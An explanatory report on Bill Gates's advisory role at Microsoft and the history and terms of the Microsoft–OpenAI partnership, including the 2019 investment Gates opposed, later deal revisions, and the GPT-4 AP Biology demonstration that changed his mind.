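# Bill Gates as Microsoft's Technology Adviser and the Microsoft–OpenAI Partnership

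## Gates's posts at Microsoft and the terms of its deal with OpenAI

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975, ran it until 2000 and has been its technology adviser since 2014. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Since 2019 Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, sold it computing power and held a licence to its technology. Gates opposed the first investment but later came to support it. He now speaks often in public about what AI will do. Whether his position at Microsoft should affect how people judge what he says about AI depends partly on what the position is and partly on how much Microsoft stands to gain from OpenAI.

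### From chief executive to adviser

Gates handed the chief executive job to Steve Ballmer in 2000 and became chairman, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates Steps Down as Member of Microsoft's Board*. He stopped working at the company day to day in June 2008 to spend more time on his foundation, but remained chairman until 4 February 2014. Satya Nadella became chief executive that year. Gates took the title of technology adviser, which he still held when he gave up his board seat on 13 March 2020.

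In its statement that day, Microsoft (2020) said Gates was leaving the board to spend more time on philanthropic work in global health, development, education and climate change. He would go on advising Nadella "and other leaders in the company". Gates gave the same reason in his own post and described a fairly active future role, writing that he would "continue to be engaged with Satya and the technical leadership" (quoted in Barr, 2020, *Bill Gates is stepping down from Microsoft’s board*). He left the board of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, at the same time. DW's *Bill Gates steps down from Microsoft board* (2020) quotes him as saying that the leadership of both companies "has never been stronger".

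A second explanation for Gates's departure from the board emerged in May 2021. Microsoft confirmed to Bass and King (*Bill Gates' involvement with employee was subject of Microsoft probe*, 2021) that a board committee had looked into a complaint, received in late 2019, that Gates had sought an intimate relationship with an employee in 2000. It also confirmed that he left before the inquiry reached a conclusion. Dow Jones had reported, citing unnamed people, that directors decided he had to go. Gates's spokeswoman acknowledged an affair but said his leaving the board "was in no way related to this matter". Neither account comes from a source who is both named and disinterested. Gates left Berkshire on the same day, which fits his own explanation fairly well but does not rule out the other.

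Whatever the cause, the change had legal consequences. Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive, oversee the business and vote on its largest commitments. US company law holds directors to duties of care and loyalty, so a director with a personal interest in a deal must tell the rest of the board and will normally leave the decision to them. The public annual report that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in this case Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), has separate items for pay, the shareholdings of directors and managers, their dealings with the company, and directors' independence. Directors must also report their trades in the company's shares, usually within two business days.

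None of these rules applies to a technology adviser as such. He has no vote, and he appears in those disclosures only if he is also an executive officer or owns a large enough block of shares. His contract may require him to keep information confidential, and insider trading law applies to him as it does to anyone with inside information. But he does not have to tell the public what he advised, what Microsoft pays him or what else he owns. Gates was a director when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI but had left the board before all the later deals.

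### How the partnership grew

Much of what outsiders know about the partnership's early years comes from the exhibits in Musk v. Altman, which included internal emails, memos and testimony. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft in a case begun in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned OpenAI's nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in California took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the case, including the claims against Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. CBS News explained that the jury's finding concerned a three-year time limit, so it left open whether OpenAI had broken any promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

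GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Still, the emails and memos have an advantage over what the same people have said since, because their writers did not yet know how the partnership would turn out. The depositions are recollections, though given under oath.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and ran its early work on Amazon's cloud. In August 2016, Altman told Musk by email that he had negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing from Microsoft, spread over three years. The companies announced in November that OpenAI would use Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, as its main cloud. At this stage, Microsoft mainly wanted to improve its reputation. An internal slide deck listed "thought leadership" in AI among the benefits,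 along with a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models.

The arrangement nearly ended after OpenAI asked in 2017 for far more computing power to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought this would be ruinously expensive, and OpenAI took the project to Google. By early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips.

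A year later Scott and Nadella wanted to invest. OpenAI had meanwhile set up a capped-profit company under its nonprofit, so that it could raise money from investors while limiting what they earned. In July 2019, over Gates's objection, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In return it received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, did not see the cap as much of a limit. She wrote to Nadella that month that it was bigger than 90% of public companies, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure.

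The investment also bought Microsoft a good deal of control. An OpenAI memo of June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed a majority vote of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it held a majority by itself and no major decision could pass without it.

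Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more in March 2021 but did not disclose the commitment until January 2023, when it announced a further investment of $10 billion. Negotiations for that round had begun in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach a $100 million revenue target to keep Microsoft investing.

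Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and the board did not consult it before dismissing Altman on 17 November 2023. Text messages from the following days suggest that Microsoft had influence despite this. It prepared a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his staff, which Nadella later estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella and Scott also told Altman which candidates for a new OpenAI board they would not accept. Altman returned to his job within the week.

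### The terms since October 2025

OpenAI later decided to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the 2019 approval rights covered this conversion. A financing round led by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year.

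Microsoft and OpenAI closed the deal on 28 October 2025. Microsoft (2025) put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder in OpenAI's for-profit company.

The deal also changed a long-standing clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. This let a party with a large financial interest in the answer decide a question on which experts disagree. The new agreement required an independent panel to verify any such declaration, and a second revision in April 2026 went further.

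| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Microsoft had first refusal on new work | No first refusal, but OpenAI could offer its API (the service through which other firms' software uses its models) only on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud; they normally ship first on Azure |
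| Microsoft's licence | Did not extend to models made after AGI | Exclusive until AGI; runs through 2032 and includes later models | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board decided | OpenAI declares, and an expert panel verifies | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Already in force | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published the April terms in identical wording. Under these terms, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to the press report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The companies did not state the cap on these payments.

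Neither company announced that the AGI clause was gone. As late as 27 February 2026, they had jointly stated that the definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, inferred that the clause had been dropped from one phrase in the April text, which makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the removal as fact. The inference seems safe. The licence and the payments now both run to fixed dates, so none of the terms the companies listed depends on AGI.

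Microsoft and OpenAI have announced no revision since, though OpenAI's ownership is still changing. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a US stock market listing on 8 June 2026. By the end of that month new funding had diluted Microsoft's stake to about 25%.

### What each side gained

According to its annual report, Microsoft had committed $13.0 billion to OpenAI by 30 June 2026, which matches the sum of the three rounds, and had paid in $11.9 billion of it. In the twelve months to that date, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share. That is about twice what it had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft discloses this revenue because its stake makes OpenAI a "related party", and an accounting rule requires companies to disclose their business with related parties.

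The revenue is growing quickly, and Hood's 2019 guess has held up well. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, cites a figure of $10 billion for the three months to 30 September 2026 from Microsoft's next quarterly filing. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices together.

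Microsoft has to pay to build and power the data centres that earn this revenue, so its profit is smaller. It is also unclear how much of the money originally comes from OpenAI's customers. GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at a little over $20 billion, which is less than Microsoft booked from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. The comparison is rough, because the two periods overlap by only six months and OpenAI was growing fast, but it suggests that investors' money has been paying part of OpenAI's Azure bill.

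The value of the stake is even less certain. On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, Nadella told investors that the company had "roughly 10Xed our investment". That multiple assumes that OpenAI as a whole is worth $500 billion, the valuation implied when the deal closed. During the negotiations, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, had estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, had estimated $353 billion, so each bank's estimate favored its client. At Morgan Stanley's lowest figure, a 27% stake would have been worth about $33 billion, less than three times the money invested. A stock market listing would replace these estimates with a market price.

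Microsoft provided OpenAI with capital and the computers on which it trained its models, when few others would have supplied either on that scale. OpenAI later bargained for independence. Six days after the October 2025 agreement, it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, its first cloud supplier, and since April 2026 it has been free to sell its products through Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept a quarter of OpenAI, a licence until 2032 and OpenAI's order for $250 billion of Azure services.

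## What Gates does as an adviser, and how much influence he has

Most of the public detail about Gates's work for Microsoft comes from his own interviews and from unnamed executives who spoke to the news site Business Insider in 2024. Gates and the executives agree that he reviews products before their release, meets the people who build them and gives Nadella his opinion. They differ on how much that opinion counts.

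### Time and tasks

When Gates became Microsoft's technology adviser in February 2014, he said in a video released with Nadella's appointment that he would have "over a third of my time available to meet with product groups" (Bekker, 2018, *Partners Liked Gates' New Role in 2014, And He's Still At It*). Business Insider later reported that Nadella had asked for 30% of his time.

By early 2023 the share of his time was much smaller. Gates told Konrad in a Forbes interview that he spent "maybe 10% of my time" with product groups, discussing what they planned to build next. Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that he spent about 15% of his time at Microsoft, according to *‘I Love Doing Product Reviews’* (Davis, 2025).

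In a working year of 250 days, 10% is 25 days, 15% is about 37 and a third is about 83. These percentages are Gates's own estimates, and they don't all measure the same thing. The 2014 figure was a promise, and the 2023 figure covered only his meetings with product groups. The increase from 10% to 15% is therefore poor evidence that his role grew. The drop from a third is probably real, although nobody has published a record of the hours he worked in the early years.

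Product reviews seem to take up much of this time. In a review, a team presents its plans or unfinished work to senior people, who question it and suggest changes. "I love doing product reviews, and [Nadella] brings me in to do that," Gates told the Journal, as quoted in TipRanks' *Billionaire Bill Gates Still “Very Close” to Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT), Supports DOGE*. When Microsoft turned 50 in 2025, GeekWire described him as a part-time adviser who regularly met Nadella and the technical and product teams to review their work.

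In a 2023 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Gates said that Microsoft involved him in "some of the research and product plans" but that he was not up to date on its hardware, GeekWire reported. He also writes memos. His main interest has long been software that can understand ordinary language. In an interview reported in OnMSFT's *Nine years after retiring from Microsoft, Bill Gates still enjoys his work*, he said this interest had influenced many of Microsoft's investments in its search engine, Bing.

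The work also helps Gates, who told Konrad that it kept him "super up-to-date" for the Gates Foundation's work in health, education and agriculture. He has also had unusual access to OpenAI. He gave the company feedback on its unreleased technology in the summer of 2022, and by the time of the Forbes interview he had seen some work newer than anything the public could use.

His place in Microsoft's organisation is less clear. In 2023 The Information's *The People Who Matter at Microsoft* included him in a chart of more than 160 top managers because Microsoft's internal organisational chart listed him, "if not as an employee". Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, replied that Gates's role had not changed in recent years and that the internal chart covers anyone "who needs access to resources" inside the company. Gates's entry therefore suggests that he used Microsoft's internal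 systems or staff often enough to need one, but it does not show that he was a manager.

### Business Insider's investigation

*Bill Gates never left*, an April 2024 Business Insider report, relied on unnamed current and former Microsoft executives. According to a summary by the business news site Quartz, they said Gates was advising Nadella on AI strategy, reviewing products, recruiting senior executives and staying involved in the partnership with OpenAI. One executive said that Nadella and his leadership team "lean on Gates very significantly" and that "His opinion is sought every time we make a major change." A former executive described Gates as "very involved with product reviews and one-on-ones with executives".

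Windows Report's *Report suggests Bill Gates remains at the helm of affairs at Microsoft* lists four senior executives among the people Gates reportedly met: Charles Lamanna, Jaime Teevan, Jeff Teper and Charlie Bell, who ran the company's security business. Gates was also helping to persuade executives to stay, according to Neowin's *Bill Gates is reportedly still very involved at Microsoft after his departure*.

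Business Insider's sources said that Gates had been meeting with OpenAI since 2016. They also credited him with brokering the partnership, which is hard to reconcile with his objection to the first investment. Quartz cites an unnamed person as saying that Altman and Gates were "good friends" and that OpenAI took Gates's advice seriously. Windows Report attributes the same words to an OpenAI spokeswoman, which would make them a company statement rather than an insider's impression.

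Two memos are the most specific evidence that his advice had results. Gates sent the first to Nadella and other executives in 2017, according to Karaahmetovic (2024), who summarised the report for the financial site Investing.com. In it, he predicted the rise of AI agents, programs that would carry out tasks for their users and be more capable than voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Gates reportedly wrote that agents would bring "the biggest revolution in computing" since people stopped typing commands and began tapping icons. He published the same sentence on his blog in November 2023, so either he reused a line from the memo or the press confused the two texts.

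Windows Central's *Bill Gates continues to 'backstage' manage Microsoft despite official departure* treats this memo as an early plan for Copilot, the AI assistant now built into Microsoft's main products. The two are similar, but that does not show that the memo led to Copilot. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train* points out that Gates had written about such agents in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, and that Microsoft had tried several automated helpers over the years, including Clippy, the animated paper clip in Office. The idea was old at Microsoft by 2017, but the company lacked a language model good enough to make it work until OpenAI provided one.

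Gates wrote the second memo after OpenAI demonstrated an early version of GPT-4 at his home in August 2022. One former executive called it "the memo". According to Neowin, Gates used it to explain how Microsoft should use the model and to argue that personal agents were finally possible. Nadella then held a company meeting and asked his teams to build AI into many of Microsoft's products. People close to Microsoft said staff treated Gates's advice as gospel.

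### Microsoft's reply

In a statement that Laptop Mag quotes, Shaw said the report's "insistence on portraying the role of Bill Gates as 'pulling strings'" was "fundamentally inaccurate and at odds with reality".

Shaw knew the company well, having spent nearly three decades shaping its public image under Gates, Ballmer and Nadella (Bishop, 2026, *Exit interview*). But his job was also to protect that image, and Microsoft had reasons to play down Gates's role. A story in which Gates still ran things would have diminished Nadella and reminded readers of the 2021 reports about Gates's conduct towards female employees. According to Windows Central, Nadella appeared to keep his distance from Gates in public after those reports.

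Shaw denied that Gates controls Microsoft, but not that he reviews products, meets executives or advises Nadella. Denying those things would have contradicted Microsoft's 2020 announcement that Gates would stay on as technology adviser, and Shaw's own remark in 2023 that the role had not changed. Nine months after Shaw's statement, Gates told the Journal how much he enjoyed his product reviews.

The unnamed executives may have had their own motives. They were close enough to know who attended which meetings, but people who prepare work for Gates to review could easily overestimate his influence on decisions Nadella makes elsewhere. Former executives may also have been describing an earlier period.

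### Consultation, influence and control

The most a Microsoft executive is quoted as saying is that Gates's opinion "is sought", which leaves open what Nadella does after hearing it. Much of the coverage went further and claimed that Gates runs the company. Windows Report described him as "at the helm", and Windows Central said he was managing from backstage.

Microsoft almost certainly consults him. Gates says so, Microsoft said in 2020 that it would continue to, and the unnamed executives agree. A four-page email that Kevin Scott sent to Nadella and Gates in 2019 also supports this. Under the heading "thoughts on OpenAI", Scott warned that Microsoft was years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reported that the email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.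 Gates was still a director at the time, so he might have received it as either a director or an adviser, but Scott was asking him to think about a technical problem, which is part of a technology adviser's job.

The evidence that Microsoft follows Gates's advice is mixed. In the OnMSFT interview, he said of the ideas in his memos that "some of those ideas they latch onto". The 2022 memo is the strongest evidence of influence, since Nadella's instruction to his teams came soon after it and was consistent with it. But Nadella had watched the same demonstration as Gates. Microsoft had also already committed $3 billion to OpenAI and was negotiating a much larger investment, so Nadella had good reason to want OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products even without the memo. The press accounts of Business Insider's report do not describe a case in which Nadella had planned something else and changed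 course after hearing from Gates, which would be convincing evidence of influence.

They do not rule one out either. Gates might have affected how quickly Microsoft moved or which products came first, and the press would rarely report minor changes that a team made after a product review. Founders can also have influence without asking for it, if employees give their passing remarks more weight than other people's. The comment about gospel suggests that something like this happened at Microsoft, but it is an impression and does not identify a decision that Gates changed.

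Nothing on record shows Gates directing Microsoft's policy. Microsoft went against his view on the largest AI decision for which both his view and the outcome are public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, reports Nadella's recollection that Gates expected him to "burn this billion dollars" on OpenAI. Nadella invested anyway, while Gates still sat on the board and so had more formal power than he has now.

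Gates's recent public positions also suggest that he does not set Microsoft's AI policy, since the company would presumably be moving more cautiously if he did. In August 2026 he called for a tax on the use of AI and a ban on replacing people with AI in some jobs. Meanwhile, Microsoft was among the companies racing to help business customers adopt AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

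### Whether he still holds the post

The latest clear confirmations of the role date from 2025. Davis noted in January that Gates's website still called him a "technical advisor", and GeekWire's anniversary interview described the work as continuing.

Gates's relations with Microsoft became more awkward in 2026, after the release of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew new attention to Gates's past meetings with him. Microsoft told Gates's team that it would be better if he missed its annual CEO Summit in May, whose guests he usually invites to dinner at his home. Business Today's *Bill Gates to not speak at Microsoft Summit* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, also quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company had already invited him for the following year. The episode is further evidence that Gates does not control Microsoft. It does not show that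 he stopped advising Nadella, because he could still review products in private without appearing at a public event.

When Gates gave interviews about AI that August, the press introduced him in other ways. GeekWire's *‘I am very concerned’* (2026) called him Microsoft's co-founder and the chair of the Gates Foundation, and the Inquirer's article called him the company's co-founder and former chief executive, who had left the board in 2020. Neither article reports whether he is still an adviser. No announcement that the role has ended has been found, so Gates probably still holds the title in late 2026, but it is uncertain how much work he now does in the role.

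It is also unclear whether Microsoft pays him. The Information's phrase "if not as an employee" does not settle this, because companies often pay outside advisers. While Gates was a director, US disclosure rules required Microsoft to report any consulting fees it paid him in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before their annual vote. The proxy statements for 2014 to 2019 are the most likely place to find a fee or an official description of the role.

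## How Gates went from doubting OpenAI to backing it

Sam Altman wanted Gates involved in OpenAI before the laboratory had a name. In June 2015, six months before the launch, he emailed Elon Musk a plan for a lab that would create the first general AI, with five people to govern it. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits published by The Verge in 2026, names the five as Altman, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide how to do that where it was not obvious. Musk's reply the same night, which The Decoder reprinted, was "Agree on all".

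The email does not show that Altman had asked Gates, but he had probably done so by October, when he told Musk that Gates had not yet committed to a donation and that he hoped to "have him locked down next week". Altman does not seem to have succeeded. A November plan put Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on the board, and OpenAI's December launch announcement did not list Gates as a donor.

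That launch surprised Microsoft. On 12 December 2015, Nadella wrote to his team, "Did we get called to participate?" in a message that GeekWire found among the court exhibits. Gates was then a Microsoft director and Nadella's technology adviser. Either Altman's approach had not got very far or Gates had treated it as private and not told Nadella.

Gates says he began meeting regularly with OpenAI's staff in 2016. In a Microsoft Research podcast released in June 2025, he recalled visiting to see a robotic arm meant to match human dexterity, software learning to play Dota 2, and GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI didn't announce GPT-2 until February 2019, so these visits must have spanned several years.

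What Gates saw did not persuade him that language models would become very useful. He did not think OpenAI's models would learn the way a person learns from a biology book, gaining knowledge they could use to pass a test and to create new medicines. He said he still doubted this when OpenAI reached GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

Many specialists agreed with Gates. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Sébastien Bubeck, then a Microsoft researcher and now at OpenAI, said on the same podcast as Gates that GPT-3 had seemed to him to be "parroting" the web. He spent about a year trying to prove mathematically that such models could never reason.

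### The objection of 2019

Kevin Scott had once been just as dismissive. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Gates on 12 June, Scott (2019) explained why he had changed his mind. He had paid little attention while OpenAI and Google's laboratories were competing to win games. He called that "a mistake", because they had since used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

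His example was BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. Even with Google's design to work from, Microsoft needed about six months to train the largest version, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Google had finished its own at least six months before Microsoft began, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Google had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to bigger models. Scott could already see the results. Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's automatic sentence completion was "getting scarily good".

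Nadella replied that day, copying in Amy Hood, that Scott's email explained "why I want us to do this". If Gates replied, his reply is not public. Most of Scott's email is still redacted. Its subject line begins with "Re:", so Scott was probably answering something Nadella or Gates had written.

There was more than one way to fix the weakness Scott had identified. If Microsoft was behind because its own deep learning teams were small and badly equipped, it could spend the money on them, and Gates wanted it to. Nadella testified in his deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own".

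Scott and Hood argued the opposite to Microsoft's board the same month, in a confidential memo asking for $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report of the trial, Scott wrote that "gaps in experience and talent" would make a home-grown programme "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what Microsoft needed to build, as Google's own AI researchers already did for Google. Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the other approaches.

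In an October 2025 interview, Nadella gave a second version of Gates's objection. "Remember this was a nonprofit," he said, "and I think Bill even said" that Microsoft was going to burn the billion dollars, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is weaker evidence than the deposition, because Nadella was speaking casually six years later and his "I think" suggests that he was not sure of the words. Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* drops this uncertainty and states that Gates objected mainly because OpenAI was a nonprofit, which is more than Nadella said.

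Both versions come from Nadella, who benefits from the story because it makes him look far-sighted and supported Microsoft's position at trial that it had taken a large risk on a laboratory nobody else would fund. No message from Gates in 2019 has become public. But Nadella gave one of the accounts under oath, and Gates has said that he doubted OpenAI's language models at the time and for at least a year afterwards, so it is safe to conclude that Gates opposed the deal. His exact reasons are less certain, though the suggested ones are compatible. Someone who thought the technology would disappoint could also have thought that a nonprofit would waste the money and that Microsoft's own engineers would spend it better.

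The board approved the investment. GeekWire's reports do not include individual directors' votes, and no minutes showing them have become public. Gates might have voted against the deal, abstained, or argued against it and then voted for it.

Gates's preference for building in-house was reasonable. Nadella conceded as much in May 2026, when he told the court that Microsoft had left much of the central development work to OpenAI and was "taking a massive dependency" on it. GeekWire reports that he called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without one. Nadella accepted that drawback and tried to limit it by securing rights to OpenAI's technology.

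### Whether Gates brokered the partnership

According to Neowin's summary, Business Insider's unnamed sources credited Gates with brokering the partnership, or at least with being one of the main forces behind it. This claim does not fit the court records well.

In 2016 Nadella contacted Altman himself, and Microsoft and OpenAI reached their first cloud deal within months. By January 2018 the relationship was in trouble. Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a larger agreement. Gates had been visiting OpenAI for about two years by then and would have been a very valuable sponsor, so Tanzer's difficulty suggests that Gates was not pressing for a deal.

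Scott's testimony suggests there were other go-betweens. Later in 2018 he had dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He learned there that OpenAI was raising $500 million through its new capped-profit company, and that Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a Microsoft director, was investing in it and joining the nonprofit's board. Scott had worried about what OpenAI's donors, specifically Hoffman, would think of its commercial plans, so the dinner removed one of his doubts. Gates opposed Microsoft's investment when it came up for decision the next year.

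Nobody has produced evidence that Gates brought Microsoft and OpenAI together, and the evidence about the 2019 deal suggests that he didn't. But he could have introduced them without liking the terms they agreed on, and the exhibits are a selection that would miss most phone calls and private conversations. His visits may also have helped to keep the companies on good terms. The unnamed executives may have been thinking of the period after 2022, when Gates had become an enthusiast.

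### The biology test

Gates described his change of mind in *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay he published in March 2023. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American school students take to earn college credit. The model had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained on. In a passage that Zee News quotes, he wrote that he expected the challenge to keep OpenAI busy for two or three years.

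OpenAI's staff returned within a few months with an early version of GPT-4. They gave it 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam, and it got 59 right. It then answered six open-ended questions, so it faced as many questions of each type as a student does. An outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5, the highest grade, which Gates compared to an A or A+ in a college course. According to the extract in OODA Loop, the group then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

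Two years later, Gates told the story a little differently. In the essay, as Thurrott quotes him, he wrote that he had been "impressed by their steady progress" since 2016 and set the challenge because he was "so excited about their work". On the 2025 podcast, he said he had doubted the language models all along, and the challenge sounds more like a brush-off, telling OpenAI to come back when its model could get a 5. The later version fits better with his opposition to the 2019 investment, which the essay omits, going straight from the meetings of 2016 to the excitement of 2022. But he could have been impressed by the laboratory and still doubted its main idea, and his forecast of two or three years suggests that he felt some of both.

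The dates do not agree either. Gates wrote that the demonstration was in September 2022, whereas other accounts put the dinner at his house in August. On the podcast he said it came about six months after the challenge, which would move the challenge back to February or March. These are ordinary slips of memory and don't cast doubt on the event itself. Bubeck remembers a meeting soon afterwards where he presented a problem he believed no language model could solve. Gates mentioned that OpenAI's people had recently been at his house with a new model and suggested trying it, and the model solved the problem on the spot.

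### Why biology, and what the result could show

Gates chose biology because he considered the exam "more than a simple regurgitation of scientific facts". Students have to interpret experiments and apply general principles to new cases. A program that had only memorised sentences should do badly at this. GeekWire reported that Gates thought the exam required enough critical thinking that passing it would be a clear breakthrough.

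Gates was also surprised for a technical reason. He had always assumed that a machine would need to store knowledge explicitly, with each fact in a place where a programmer could find it. A language model instead learns by adjusting its parameters to predict text, and its knowledge is spread through them in a form that even its makers can barely read. Gates called it "a bit weird" that this worked. The test examined whether knowledge stored in this form was useful, and the result was good evidence that it was. OpenAI's general-purpose model could answer college-level questions across a whole subject and explain its answers in writing well enough to satisfy an examiner.

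The result was weaker evidence of reasoning because the model might have seen similar questions in training and answered some from memory. AP Biology is a popular exam, and many past papers, model answers and revision guides are online. Gates's condition that the model not be specifically trained on the questions did not rule out its having seen similar ones, and he could not check because OpenAI kept its training data secret.

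OpenAI addressed the problem in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, which is the best published evidence about the model Gates saw. OpenAI stated that it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for exams and that a minority of the exam questions had appeared in its training data. To find these, OpenAI took short strings of characters from each question and searched the training data for exact matches. It then scored each exam with and without the matching questions and reported the lower score. GPT-4 still got a 5 in AP Biology. However, OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of search can miss a question if the wording differs slightly.

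The report also shows that the result depended heavily on the choice of exam. A 3 is normally considered a pass, and GPT-4 got a 4 in AP Chemistry and in the harder of the two AP Calculus exams, but only a 2 in both English Literature and English Language. If Gates had chosen either English exam, GPT-4 would have failed his test. GPT-3.5, the previous model, got a 4 in biology, so it would have passed too. Gates said on the podcast that he had asked for a 5, but in the essay he wrote only that the model had to pass, which was a much lower bar than he seems to have realised.

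OpenAI was probably well into training GPT-4 when Gates set his challenge, since it finished in August 2022 and training on that scale takes months. It did not build the model in response to him. Gates was surprised by how soon OpenAI came back, but that was partly because of when he set the challenge.

OpenAI also ran the demonstration itself while it was seeking billions of dollars from Microsoft. The outside marker was a useful safeguard, but Gates did not name the marker, and other people cannot repeat the exercise without the questions and answers. Even a perfectly run exam would not have settled whether the score meant what Gates hoped. A student who scores a 5 can usually do other things in biology too, but the same may not be true of a machine. On the podcast, Bubeck made this point about the US medical licensing exam, which he called a great test of human beings but "not a great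 test to give to an AI".

Gates saw the model get one question completely wrong. It had done so well on the others that the guests at first assumed they were the ones in error. The mistake came from a weakness in mathematics that people later found throughout the early models, although a student with the same biology score would rarely be so weak in arithmetic.

Gates soon had evidence beyond the dinner. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, tested the model on two stages of the medical licensing exam, among many other things, and sent Gates a report of a couple of hundred pages. Lee was not a neutral judge, since he worked for OpenAI's largest investor, but he could choose his own questions and OpenAI did not stage the tests.

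### March 2023 and the $10 billion

Gates published his essay on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that he had seen only two revolutionary demonstrations of technology in his life. The first was in 1980, when he and Charles Simonyi, a programmer who later joined Microsoft, were at a demonstration of a graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons on which Microsoft later built its fortune. The second was GPT's biology exam, which Gates called "the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface". He predicted that AI would make people more productive and could reduce some of the world's worst inequities, beginning with the deaths of about 5 million young children a year.

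Gates had completely changed his mind about the technology. The success of GPT-4 does not fully settle the separate question of whether Microsoft should have bought the technology from OpenAI or developed its own. Microsoft might have built something as good with the same money, although Scott's email about BERT suggests that it would have taken years longer.

By the time the essay appeared, Microsoft had already announced its further $10 billion investment. Gates saw the demonstration four or five months before that announcement, so his change of mind could in principle have influenced the decision. But Microsoft was already moving towards the deal in April 2022, when, by Gates's own dating, he had not yet set the biology test. That month, as the company prepared to invest the money, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next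 Microsoft. He was thinking of the early 1980s, when IBM let a small supplier called Microsoft provide the software for its personal computer and lost control of the market.

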